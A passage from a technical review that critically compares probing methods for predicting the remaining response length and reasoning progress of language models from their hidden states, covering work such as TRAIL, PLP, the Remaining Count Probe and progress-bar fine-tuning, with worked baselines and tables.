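Other ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, are consistent with this interpretation. Removing the draft decoder raised the error more than removing any other part, including the combination of several layers. Replacing standard attention with gated attention, which learns to scale down the attention output, consistently lowered the error. Learning to predict length did not noticeably reduce the share of draft tokens that the large model accepted. A server that already uses this kind of speculative decoding can therefore add length prediction with little extra computation. Other servers would have to run the whole draft module just to predict length.

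Wen and colleagues did not compare OUTLETS with EGTP, so it is unclear how a learned way of combining positions compares with entropy weighting. They did test whether OUTLETS transfers to other kinds of prompt. Trained only on LMSYS conversations with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens, OUTLETS had an error of 397.9 tokens on GSM8K and 506.6 on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. They point out that these errors are only 25.5 and 21.8 percent of the mean response lengths.

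OUTLETS looks less accurate when compared with a constant guess. If the lengths followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviations of 756 tokens on GSM8K and 826 on HumanEval, always guessing the test set's median would give average errors of about 603 and 659 tokens. By that rough estimate, OUTLETS's error is 0.66 times that of a constant guess on GSM8K and 0.77 times on HumanEval. OUTLETS wasn't trained on lengths from either dataset, so even this partial transfer suggests that it learned more than the typical lengths of chat responses.

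## Remaining length decoded while the model writes

Once a model is writing, its hidden states can reflect both the prompt and the tokens sampled so far, so a probe that reads those states can correct a length estimate made at the end of the prompt.

The target is now the remaining length, r_t = T − t, where t is the number of response tokens written so far. It reaches zero when the model produces EOS.

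### The countdown baseline

Remaining length falls by exactly one with every token, and following it down takes only subtraction. The countdown baseline starts from a prompt-end estimate, written T̂_0, and predicts

r_t ≈ max(T̂_0 − t, 0).

Counting down from the initial length estimate T̂_0 uses no hidden states after the prompt. Until the number of tokens written, t, reaches T̂_0, the error is the same at every position, because (T̂_0 − t) − (T − t) = T̂_0 − T, where T is the actual length. If the response is longer than T̂_0, the prediction then stays at zero and the error shrinks as fewer tokens remain.

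Suppose every response in a dataset had exactly 200 tokens. Always guessing that 100 tokens remain would be off by 50 on average, while a countdown from 200 would always be right. A probe that only tracked position would therefore do far better than the constant guess, even though it had learned nothing from what the model wrote. The countdown is the more informative comparison because it already accounts for position.

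A predictor that reads every hidden state can be less accurate than counting down from its first estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B on ShareGPT, Wen and colleagues report an error of 90.4 tokens during writing for their ordinary hidden-state predictor and 67.6 for OUTLETS. Counting down from the ordinary predictor's first estimate would have given an error of at most 84.9 tokens.

Merzouk and colleagues use this baseline and write its formula as max(T̂_0 − t − 1, 0). This is one token too low under their definition of r_t, perhaps because their code numbers tokens from zero. The difference can change an average error by at most one token.

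### TRAIL

TRAIL, the competitor to EGTP mentioned above, predicts the remaining length again after every token. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, built it for Llama-3-8B and tested it on Alpaca prompts. They first trained a predictor on each of the model's 32 layers, using 1,000 prompts, and found the lowest errors in layers 10 to 15. They then collected more than 7 million hidden states from those layers, each paired with the remaining length, and chose layer 11.

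The predictor takes the 4,096 numbers in a layer-11 state, passes them through 512 intermediate units, and outputs a probability for each of ten bins. The bins cover remaining lengths from 0 to 512 tokens, so each is 51.2 tokens wide. Shahout and colleagues call this a linear classifier, but the intermediate units make it nonlinear. Before the model writes its first token, the predictor uses the average state over the prompt. After that, it uses the state of the latest token.

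The predictions jump around from one token to the next, so TRAIL smooths them with a Bayesian update, which combines an earlier estimate with new evidence. Write p_t for the network's bin probabilities after token t, and q_t for the smoothed ones, starting from q_0 = p_0. Each update has two steps:

prior_t = M × q_(t−1)

q_t(i) = prior_t(i) × p_t(i) / (sum over all bins j of prior_t(j) × p_t(j))

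The transition matrix M accounts for the token just written. If remaining lengths are spread evenly within a bin w tokens wide, a fraction 1/w of them cross into the next shorter bin with each token, so M moves that share of each bin's probability down one bin. The second step multiplies the result by the new prediction and rescales the product to sum to one. As in EGTP, the length estimate is the mean of the resulting distribution.

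With three ten-token bins, for example, the network might first give the highest probability to the middle bin, then one token later switch abruptly to the bin for the longest remaining lengths.

| | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Estimate in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction, q_0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 15.0 |
| After the shift, prior_1 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 14.2 |
| New prediction, p_1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 20.0 |
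| Product | 0.017 | 0.219 | 0.054 | |
| Rescaled, q_1 | 0.059 | 0.755 | 0.186 | 16.3 |

The shifted row adds up to 0.99 because the missing 0.01 is the chance that the response would have ended by now. The network's estimate rises from 15 to 20 tokens, but the smoothed estimate rises only to 16.3. Each time TRAIL shifts the row, it moves a tenth of the probability down by ten tokens, which lowers the estimate by about one token regardless of what the hidden states contain.

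The rule above follows the paper's prose, in which each updated estimate becomes the starting point for the next. The printed formula computes prior_t from prior_(t−1) instead of from q_(t−1), so only the first and current predictions affect the result. Both versions give the same first update. If the network repeated its prediction of (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) at the second token, the rule in the prose would give 17.7 tokens, because the evidence for a longer response builds up, and the printed formula would give 16.0.

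The preprint of the same title by Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024) contains the same formula. The conference version changed only the starting value, from q_0 to prior_0. This makes the printed rule complete, but it still doesn't match the description in the text. Both versions also have an appendix that prints M with the 1/w entries on the wrong side of the diagonal. As printed, that matrix would move probability towards longer bins and raise the estimate with every token. This is probably a misprint, but neither version makes clear which rule produced the published prediction errors.

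Even the rule in the prose would make the smoothed estimate too confident after a run of similar predictions. It multiplies the probabilities as if each prediction were independent evidence, but neighbouring hidden states mostly contain the same information.

Shahout and colleagues report that a BERT model given only the prompt had 2.66 times the error of TRAIL's smoothed predictions. BERT predicts the total length once, so the meaning of this ratio depends on how they scored that prediction as the response grew. For a chart of predicted against actual remaining length, they subtracted one from BERT's prediction for each token written, but they don't say whether they did the same when calculating the ratio. If they compared the unchanged prediction with the remaining length at every token, much of the gap would come from not subtracting the tokens already written.

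If they did count down, the ratio would still combine two advantages of TRAIL, which reads the served model's hidden states instead of the text and can revise its estimate. Counting down from TRAIL's first prediction would show how much the revision contributes, but the paper has no such baseline.

A preliminary test on a smaller model, Ministral-3b, suggests that smoothing can make up for a poor choice of layer. After smoothing, the error was 39.0 tokens for the best layer, layer 10, and 46.2 for the worst, layer 0, which presumably contains the least context. Part of the accuracy must come from the first prediction and the built-in countdown, which help whichever layer the network reads.

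### Combining layers and earlier tokens

TRAIL reads one layer at a time. In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) combined layers 8 to 15. They generated responses to 1,000 Alpaca prompts with three models and predicted the remaining length at every token. One type of predictor averages, adds or joins the eight layers' states and, like TRAIL, outputs bin probabilities. The other is a graph network that treats each layer's state as a node, connects all the nodes to each other, and outputs a length directly. The table gives average errors in tokens.

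| Predictor | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, one layer | 15.3 | 18.4 | 27.8 |
| Average of eight layers | 15.7 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| Eight layers joined end to end | 14.1 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Graph network | 9.5 | 13.6 | 25.4 |

Piotrowski and colleagues conclude that the graph network does better because it models the relations between layers. The design makes that unlikely. In the usual form of graph convolution, each node takes the average over itself and all its neighbours, and the network then applies the same weights W to every node:

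new state of node i = ReLU(W × (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_8) / 8),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When every node is a neighbour of every other, the right-hand side is identical for all eight. After one step the nodes no longer differ, and the graph network amounts to a small network applied to the average of the layers.

The plain average has the same input as the graph network, but its error on Gemma is 15.7 tokens, compared with the graph network's 9.5. The gap more likely comes from the training target, since Piotrowski and colleagues trained the graph network directly on absolute error, the measure they report, and trained the other predictors on bins. Concatenating the layers, which keeps them separate, lowered the error by 8 to 10 percent for all three models compared with TRAIL's single layer. This is better evidence that layers complement each other, although the concatenated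 version also has eight times as many weights.

These errors look small compared with others in this field because the responses were short, mostly no longer than 150 tokens. If every response had exactly 150 tokens, always guessing the same remaining length would give an average error of about 37 tokens, and counting down from 150 would give no error. The paper reports neither baseline, and it doesn't describe how it divided the data into training and test sets. If tokens from one response ended up in both, the predictor could partly rely on matching test tokens to responses from its training data. The relative errors the paper lists are also implausible. An average relative error of 0.48 percent on Gemma, together with an average error of 9.5 tokens, would require positions with nearly 2,000 tokens remaining.

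Xie and colleagues also extend EGTP to use the states of the tokens already written. Their method, Progressive Length Prediction (PLP), joins these states to the entropy-weighted prompt vector and passes the result to the same kind of prediction head, which now estimates the remaining length. The training loss is averaged over all steps of the response. The joined input grows with every token, but the head takes a fixed-size vector, so there must be another pooling step that their description leaves out.

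On the reinforcement-learning prompts in ForeLen, PLP lowered the error from 95.2 to 80.9 tokens, with most of the improvement in the first few steps. Xie and colleagues don't compare PLP with a countdown. But a countdown's error stays flat until responses start to run longer than estimated, so the early drop probably reflects new information.

That information may come from the prompt rather than the response, however. Most of these prompts instruct the model to open with a fixed tag, so the first tokens reveal little about how a particular response will develop. They do add a hidden state that can draw on the whole prompt. EGTP may have diluted such a state by also giving weight to earlier tokens. Starting PLP from the last prompt token's state would show whether the early gain remains.

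Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, go beyond probing and train an entire language model to estimate the remaining length of another model's responses. Instead of r_t itself, their model predicts

G_t = −(1 − γ^(r_t)),

where γ is slightly below one. This keeps the target between −1 and 0 however long the response is. They choose γ so that the 99th-percentile length corresponds to −0.99. If that length were 1,000 tokens, 100 remaining tokens would correspond to −0.37 and 500 to −0.90, leaving little room to distinguish among the longest responses. Converting a predicted average of G_t back into tokens also gives less than the average remaining length, because the curve flattens out.

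On about 108,000 partial responses from Qwen2.5-7B to mathematics problems, the trained model's error was 155.6 tokens, compared with 218.7 for PLP. The comparison doesn't show whether a frozen model's states already contain more information than PLP extracts or whether the additional training produced it. It again lacks a countdown.

### The Remaining Count Probe

Merzouk and colleagues do include one. Their Remaining Count Probe is a single linear layer that predicts r_t from the hidden states of all the model's layers at the current token. It doesn't receive t, so any information about position has to come from those states. The countdown starts from the length predicted by the Completion Length Probe, their linear probe on the prompt-end state. Each cell in the table gives the average error in tokens for the constant median, the countdown and the Remaining Count Probe, in that order.

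| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 / 44.0 / 36.6 | 124.3 / 94.5 / 76.7 | 91.7 / 82.9 / 66.9 |
| MATH | 151.2 / 123.3 / 109.9 | 178.8 / 131.9 / 123.1 | 161.4 / 132.2 / 122.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 / 123.3 / 123.6 | 184.8 / 127.2 / 133.5 | 171.1 / 141.1 / 138.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 / 129.1 / 131.5 | 219.0 / 191.8 / 196.0 | 179.7 / 158.2 / 133.6 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 / 60.9 / 50.1 | 151.0 / 140.9 / 116.8 | – |
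| Count | 117.8 / 29.8 / 34.4 | 116.5 / 31.6 / 33.4 | 197.5 / 137.8 / 69.5 |
| Countdown | 117.8 / 4.8 / 4.4 | 117.8 / 8.6 / 4.5 | 200.2 / 37.4 / 20.8 |

The probe beats the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them it also beats the countdown by more than a token, in two it comes within a token of it, and in five it does worse by more than a token. The off-by-one formula cannot reverse any of these wins or losses, because the smallest win is 2.5 tokens and the smallest loss is 1.8.

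For Llama on GSM8K, the probe improves on the constant by 33.6 tokens, but the countdown alone improves on it by 26.1, so more than three-quarters of the gain requires no hidden state from the response. On ordinary questions, the probe beats the countdown in 10 of 14 cases, by 2 to 19 percent. Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these did far worse, so having many weights does not explain the probe's advantage.

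The two counting tasks show what makes remaining length easy to decode. If each number and each space takes one token, a model that has just written the number k in the Countdown task has 2k + 1 tokens left. The probe needs only the current number, and its error for Llama is 4.4 tokens. In the Count task, the model has 2 × (n − k) + 1 tokens left, where n is the number it has to reach. The probe needs both the target and the current number, and its error rises to 34.4 tokens.

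Mistral's improvement on Count is large simply because the countdown started from its prompt-end probe's estimate, which was off by 135 tokens on that task.

Some of the probe's advantage may still come from position alone. In the earlier example, a prompt's responses have 40, 80, 120 or 600 tokens, and the countdown starts from the median of 80. After 100 tokens, it predicts that none are left, but the actual remainder must be 20 or 500. Guessing 20 would give a lower expected error and requires knowing only the prompt's length distribution and the current position. A baseline that revised its estimate this way whenever a response exceeded it would be stronger and still wouldn't read any new hidden states, but Merzouk and colleagues don't test one.

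The Remaining Count Probe also has more training data. Each response provides only one state at the end of the prompt but another for every token generated, which comes to well over a million for Llama on GSM8K. Better training alone could therefore let the probe beat a countdown from the prompt-end probe's prediction, even if the later states held no additional information.

The probes' losses to the countdown are also uncertain. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the errors by less than a token, but Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on the same datasets for another experiment, and some of those errors differ much more from the main comparison. For Olmo on OpenThoughts, the error was 178.0 tokens in that experiment and 196.0 in the main comparison, with the same constant baseline in both. With the lower error, the probe would clearly beat the countdown instead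 of losing to it. The general pattern in the table is therefore more reliable than any single comparison decided by a few tokens.

That other experiment tested each probe on datasets it was not trained on. Probes trained on ordinary questions did better than always predicting the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only two of 28, both trained on Count and tested on Countdown. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a counting probe can rely on any direction in the hidden state that tracks the number in the prompt, which doesn't help on other kinds of task, while a probe trained on varied questions has to use something more general.

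Transfer between ordinary datasets was uneven too. The Llama probe trained on OpenThoughts had an error of 133.1 tokens on MMLU-Pro, well below the constant's 172.5, but its error on GSM8K was 107.9, compared with 70.2 for the constant. A probe trained on long responses may overestimate short ones and still rank them correctly, so it can fail this test and still detect something about length.

Merzouk and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, using GSM8K, to find which layers encode the remaining length. Errors were high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network, and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. Like TRAIL's results, this pattern suggests that much of the signal is present by the middle of the network. A probe on all layers together did better than any single-layer probe. It did far better than the probe on layer 0,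 which contains only the current token's embedding, so the identity of that token cannot account for most of the accuracy.

### The test at "Wait"

The constant and the countdown never rise as a response continues, but the Remaining Count Probe's estimate can. Merzouk and colleagues looked for rises at the token "Wait", which they took as a sign that the model was retracting something it had just written. They used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because stronger models rarely retract on such easy problems. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 responses.

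In one response, the model stated an age in bold, as it might at the end of a solution. The estimate dropped as low as 6 tokens, then climbed back to 71 by the end of the sentence. When the model next wrote "Wait", the estimate jumped to 277. The response had 802 tokens left, so the jump was in the right direction but far too small. Merzouk and colleagues chose this example from the responses with the largest errors.

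For the systematic test, they searched all 1,287 evaluation responses and found 55 occurrences of "Wait" in 45 of them. At each one, they measured how much the estimate changed from the previous token and compared this with the changes at 100 other tokens from different responses. They matched these tokens by position, to within 100 tokens, and by the size of the probe's errors over the whole response, and excluded any within ten tokens of a "Wait".

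| | At "Wait" | At matched tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 55 | 5,500 |
| Average change in the estimate | +72.8 | −0.7 |
| Median change | +73.0 | −1.1 |
| Share of changes upwards | 95% | 48% |

In a permutation test that allowed for several events in one response, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in 10,000. "Wait" had the largest average rise of the 7,938 distinct tokens in these responses, but this ranking uses the same responses, so it isn't independent confirmation. Of the 55 events, 53 came from the quarter of responses on which the probe was least accurate.

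The true remaining length drops by one at every token, including "Wait". A rise in the estimate there can still be correct, because a response that seemed about to end turns out to have more to come. The probe could be detecting this from the model's state, or it could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears.

Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, since they did not match the comparison tokens by identity. "Wait" tends to come before long remainders in the training data, so giving it a positive weight would improve a probe's predictions. The probe can easily do this because it reads layer 0 along with the other layers, and the layer 0 state at "Wait" is always the same vector. The weights on that layer therefore add a fixed amount that depends only on the token.

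The poor results from layer 0 don't exclude this, because a lookup table can be useless on average and still give accurate predictions for one word. The jump lasts for several tokens, which a higher prediction at "Wait" alone would not explain. But the tokens that follow, as in "that can't be right", could have positive weights of their own, and later layers could record that "Wait" had just occurred.

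In *Length Value Model*, Zhang and colleagues report that words such as "wait", "think" and "try" raise their model's estimate of the remaining length, while "therefore" and "clearly" lower it. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that had memorised the typical remaining length after each word would show the same changes.

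An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing cases where the token is the same but what follows it differs. At each "Wait", a researcher would have the model continue the response 20 times from just before the token and 20 times from just after it, and record the median remaining length for each set. The difference between the medians measures how much the retraction adds to the expected length. It might be 20 tokens at one "Wait", where the model only rechecks a sum, and 400 at another, where it starts the problem again.

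The probe's estimate will rise by about the same amount in both cases if the probe has a fixed weight for the token, but more in the second if it detects how much work is coming. Training the probe only on responses without "Wait" would make the test stricter, because the probe could not have learned a weight for that token from examples. Fifty-five events may be too few to show a clear relationship, but harder problems would produce more.

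## Position, progress and remaining length compared

A probe can predict the remaining length, T − t, from hidden states that contain only a related quantity, such as position (the number of tokens written so far, t) or progress (the fraction of the total length T already written, t/T). Within a single response, position and progress both rise as the remaining length falls. Across responses, the same position or progress can correspond to different remaining lengths. After 50 tokens, a 100-token response has 50 tokens left, while a 1,000-token response has 950. At the halfway point, they have 50 and 500 tokens left.

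| Point of comparison | Total length | Position | Progress | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at token 90 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 910 |
| Both 90% complete | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 100 |
| Both 10 tokens from the end | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| | 1,000 | 990 | 99% | 10 |

At token 90 of both a 100-token and a 1,000-token response, a position probe should output 90. A progress probe should output 90 percent for the shorter response and 9 percent for the longer one, and a remaining-length probe should output 10 and 910 tokens. Only position doesn't depend on what the model has yet to write, so a serving system can get it by counting the tokens generated.

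Position, progress and remaining length would each determine the other two if all responses had the same length, so no experiment could show which one a probe was using. The most informative test sets therefore contain responses of very different lengths.

If a hidden state contained t and an estimate of T as separate components, a linear probe could estimate the remaining length, T − t, by giving them weights of −1 and 1. It could not compute progress, t/T, exactly, because a weighted sum cannot divide one component by another.

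### Predicting remaining length from position alone

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of responses with 150, 200 and 250 tokens. A probe that uses only position can predict a remaining length of 200 − t, the typical length minus the number of tokens already written, and zero after token 200. Its average error over all positions is 31.2 tokens, compared with 54.2 for always predicting the median remaining length. The probe therefore cuts the error by 42 percent using no information about a particular response except the current position.

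The countdown baseline detects such a probe. Starting the countdown from the dataset's median length, instead of an estimate made at the end of the prompt, would isolate what position contributes. In this example, that countdown would match the probe exactly.

In a control experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the remaining lengths within each response before training a probe. The probe could still learn that a response was long, but not how far along each token was. Its error was 67.6 tokens, barely below the 70.2 from predicting a constant, while a probe trained on the unshuffled lengths reached 34.5. Information about a response's total length is therefore of little use here without the token's position.

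### Probes trained on position

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict position directly. They had Llama, Phi and Qwen models shorten sentences from a Google summarization dataset. When a model produced its nth token, they saved its internal vectors with the label n. They then trained a small network with 100 intermediate units to predict n, and scored it with

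R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the labels and their mean).

The score is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect predictions. The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B when the prompt didn't request a particular length. The "running sum" is the hidden state at that point in the layer.

| Vector | First layer | Second layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
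| Attention output | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Running sum after attention | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Running sum after feed-forward | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The second layer's attention output predicted position most reliably, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99 in 26 of 27 combinations of model and prompt. Position appears this early because these models encode the order of tokens inside attention, by rotating vectors through angles that depend on each token's place in the text.

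The feed-forward network computes its output from the running sum alone, and that output scores 0.84, so the sum must contain position even though it scores 0.00. The probe failed to extract position, possibly because the token's embedding is much larger than what attention adds to it. Moon and colleagues instead take the 0.00 as a sign that the first layer's input contains little length information, which then accumulates through the layers.

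They describe their results as showing how models encode output length. However, the probe's target is t, so a perfect probe would output 90 for both the 100-token and the 1,000-token response. Their comparison of prompts supports the narrower reading that the models encode t. The most detailed prompt stated the length of the source sentence and how many tokens to keep and delete. Such prompts give better control over summary length but did not consistently raise R².

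Single units gave a different pattern in Llama-2-13B, where Moon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 5,120 units in the second layer's attention output. The best unit scored 0.11 without a requested length and 0.38 with the most detailed prompt. A unit that tracked the tokens left could also score well on this test, because remaining length falls by one whenever position rises by one. The higher score might therefore come from a unit that compares position with the requested length or from a clearer record of position, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

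They also multiplied the highest-scoring units by a constant while the model generated text. With the most detailed prompt, positive factors such as 10 made Llama-2-13B's summaries shorter, and negative ones made them longer. In one example, a seven-word summary shrank to six words at a factor of 10 and grew to 19 at −10. Scaling the lowest-scoring units had almost no effect.

The high-scoring units therefore affect when the model stops, but they may record how much it has already written rather than an intended length. The method also failed to control length in models with grouped-query attention, where attention heads share some computations, until Moon and colleagues fine-tuned those models on the summarization task.

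### Length counted and length intended

At the end of a response, position and total length are the same number. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at this point with probes at the start. LARFT is a training method that teaches a model to follow requests such as "write 300 words". It rewards the model for coming close to the requested length and trains it to count the words in its own responses.

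The probing test used 100 prompts with requested lengths of between 128 and 512 words. Ridge regressions predicted the length of Qwen2.5-7B's finished response from one layer's hidden state at either the first or the last generated token. At the first token, the correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10 of 28. At the last token, it was already high in layer 2.

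Zhang and colleagues interpret the first result as planning and the second as awareness of what the model has written. Position alone is enough to explain the second result, and its early appearance fits what Moon and colleagues found in the second layer. The first result cannot come from position, which is 1 for every response, but the prompts state a target, so a probe can succeed by recovering the requested number. The rise around layer 10 may only show that attention has brought that number to the current token by then.

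The model trained with LARFT had the highest correlations at the first token, but again, better planning isn't needed to explain this. On the benchmark that supplied the prompts, training reduced the average deviation from the requested length from 31 to 11 percent. The requested length therefore became a better predictor of the actual length, and any probe that recovers the requested length from the hidden states would improve too. A baseline that uses the requested length alone would show whether the hidden states add any information. The correlations are also uncertain, because each regression fit thousands of weights to only 80 training prompts.

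Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found that Llama-3.1-70B represents position and target length as separate quantities. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current token with "key" vectors from earlier tokens, and draws the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In three heads of layer 18, the queries encode the current position and the keys at certain tokens encode a target length. The query and key match best when the position equals the target.

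When the model had to write a sentence with a set number of words, the heads' combined output grew as the sentence approached that number. A remaining-length probe could use this kind of signal, but a position probe would miss it. However, Dunefsky and colleagues plot the output against the fraction of the sentence written, so the plot alone doesn't separate progress from the number of words left. At 90 percent, a 10-word sentence has one word left and a 20-word sentence has two.

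### The thinking progress vector

Progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 over every response, so always guessing 0.5 gives an average error of about 0.25, however long or varied the responses are.

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, fitted a linear probe for progress through a model's reasoning, leaving out the final answer. For token j of a reasoning trace with N tokens, the prediction is

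estimated j/N = θ_1·h_1 + θ_2·h_2 + … + θ_d·h_d,

where h is the final layer's hidden state. They call the list of weights θ the thinking progress vector. They used two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two sets of maths problems, with five responses to each of 30 problems per set. About a fifth of the data went into testing, or roughly six problems per set.

A nonlinear network did no better than the vector. A recurrent network, which reads the hidden states in order and keeps a memory of them, had a lower error, and its estimates rose smoothly and steadily. But a recurrent network can count the tokens it has read, so its lower error may come from counting rather than from additional information in the states.

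Eisenstadt and colleagues compare the vector with these more complex predictors, but not with dividing the current position by a typical length. Two of their observations suggest that it uses more than position. Its error was low for short and long traces alike, whereas dividing by one typical length would underestimate progress in short traces and overestimate it in long ones. Predicted progress also often dropped when the model began to check its answer with another method, and position never drops. The drops could still come from particular words, as with the jumps at "Wait", and Eisenstadt and colleagues found that certain words do shift the prediction in a characteristic direction. (They also shortened the reasoning by pushing hidden states along the vector.)

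Xie and colleagues used the vector as one of the baselines for EGTP, their length predictor, and found it much less accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's average error was 401 tokens, compared with 103 for EGTP. On GPT-4's chat responses, the errors were 340 and 87 tokens.

This is weak evidence about whether the vector tracks progress. At the end of the prompt, progress is zero for every response, so it can't be used to predict length. Later, one can estimate the total length as T = t/p, where t is the number of tokens generated so far and p is the predicted progress, but small errors in p early in a response cause very large errors in T. At token 90 of the 1,000-token response, the correct p is 0.09. An estimate of 0.04 would give a length of 2,250 tokens, and an estimate of 0.14 would give 643. At token 90 of the 100-token response, where the correct p is 0.9, errors of the same size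 would give 106 and 95 tokens. In describing this baseline, Xie and colleagues don't explain how they converted progress into length.

### Sorting reasoning tokens into tenths

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested progress probes on far more data. They had three small reasoning models each solve about 25,000 maths problems, and trained linear probes to predict which tenth of the reasoning trace each token was in. They trained only on traces up to 16,000 tokens long and kept the longer ones for a separate test.

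On new traces within the limit, accuracy ranged from 27 to 36 percent, depending on the model and layer, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. On the longer traces, it ranged from 13 to 25 percent. The table gives the results for the middle layer, with the average error in tenths of a trace.

| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Error | Accuracy, longer traces | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
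| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 | 13.1% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 | 25.2% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 | 21.2% | 2.02 |

Always choosing the fifth tenth would give an error of 2.5. The probes do well by comparison on traces within the limit, where the Qwen3-4B probe's error is less than half that. On longer traces, the DeepScaleR probe's error is higher than 2.5, although its accuracy is still slightly above chance.

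Splitting the data by length makes the long traces especially hard for the probes. At any given position, a long trace is less complete than every trace in the training data. At token 8,000, for example, a trace within the 16,000-token limit is at least half finished, while a longer one is less than half finished. A probe that relied on position would therefore overestimate progress throughout the test. The drop in accuracy suggests that the probes rely on position to some extent, though they may also fail because they were never trained on states beyond token 16,000.

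Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also gave the probe the hidden states of two tokens from the end of the prompt, which slightly lowered accuracy within the limit for every model and layer. They suggest that the current token's state already contains most of the relevant information. Another possibility is that a linear probe cannot make good use of an estimate of total length, because it would have to divide by that estimate.

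### Progress bars that a model prints

The same researchers trained the three models to print their progress as a percentage while reasoning. They inserted the correct percentage after each segment of existing reasoning traces and fine-tuned the models on these traces. Because the percentages appeared at fairly regular intervals, a model could learn to continue the series without using the content of its reasoning. To discourage this, they hid earlier percentages at random in a second version of the training, with a probability that rose to one half.

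The next table gives the average errors on three sets of maths problems. The "mean length" baseline divides the current position by the average trace length for that model and problem set. The "previous report" baseline extrapolates from the last percentage the model printed. For example, if the model printed 20 percent at token 500, the estimated total is 2,500 tokens, so the baseline predicts 24 percent at token 600.

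| Model | Earlier reports in training | Printed progress | Mean length | Previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | visible | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | partly hidden | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.291 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | visible | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.292 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | partly hidden | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-4B | visible | 0.237 | 0.234 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-4B | partly hidden | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.168 |

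Four of the six models do worse than the mean-length baseline. The baseline uses only position, but it has the advantage of using the lengths of the test traces. If the reports are evenly spaced, three of the models would have done better by always printing 50 percent. Only Qwen3-4B with partly hidden reports clearly beats the baseline, with an error about a third lower. The result for the corresponding DeepScaleR model is doubtful because the paper's main results give its error as 0.295 instead of 0.218.

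Qwen3-4B only narrowly beats the previous-report baseline, 0.162 to 0.168. This doesn't mean that the model merely extrapolates, because the baseline works from the latest report, which includes any revision the model has made so far. Extrapolating from the first report alone would show how much the later revisions add.

Probes on the original models were sometimes more accurate than the printed percentages. For DeepScaleR, on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe was off by 15.7 percentage points and the version trained with visible reports by 26.7, at the same positions in the same traces. For Qwen3-4B, the version trained with partly hidden reports was the most accurate on traces up to this length, and a probe was the most accurate on longer ones.

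On a set of logic and spatial puzzles, the models' errors were 0.157 to 0.265, similar to their errors in mathematics. Dividing position by the median length for each type of puzzle gave lower errors, from 0.008 to 0.120. An error as low as 0.008 is possible only if nearly all traces for a given type of puzzle had the same length, perhaps because they reached the token limit. In that case, progress is just position on a different scale, and predicting it accurately doesn't require any information about the reasoning.

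### How much progress varies from one point

Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because a model can continue the same partial trace in different ways. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this variation by cutting 500 traces per model at six points each and having the original model continue eight times from each cut. They then calculated how far along the cut was in each completed trace, and how far these progress values were from their average.

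The average distance was 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.059 for DeepScaleR and 0.027 for Qwen3-4B. These figures slightly understate the unavoidable error, but the errors of the printed percentages are far larger, so the percentages could be considerably more accurate.

A small error in estimated progress can correspond to a large relative error in remaining length. Suppose a model has written 900 tokens and is equally likely to need 50 or 150 more. Its progress is either 95 or 86 percent, so an estimate of 90 percent would be off by about 5 percentage points either way. A prediction of 100 remaining tokens would be off by 50, half the predicted amount.

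## Scheduling requests by predicted length

A server stores vectors for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, which grows until the request ends. According to Shahout and colleagues, a single 512-token request takes up at least 2.3 gigabytes with the largest version of GPT-3. A server can therefore run only a limited number of requests at once, and the rest must queue.

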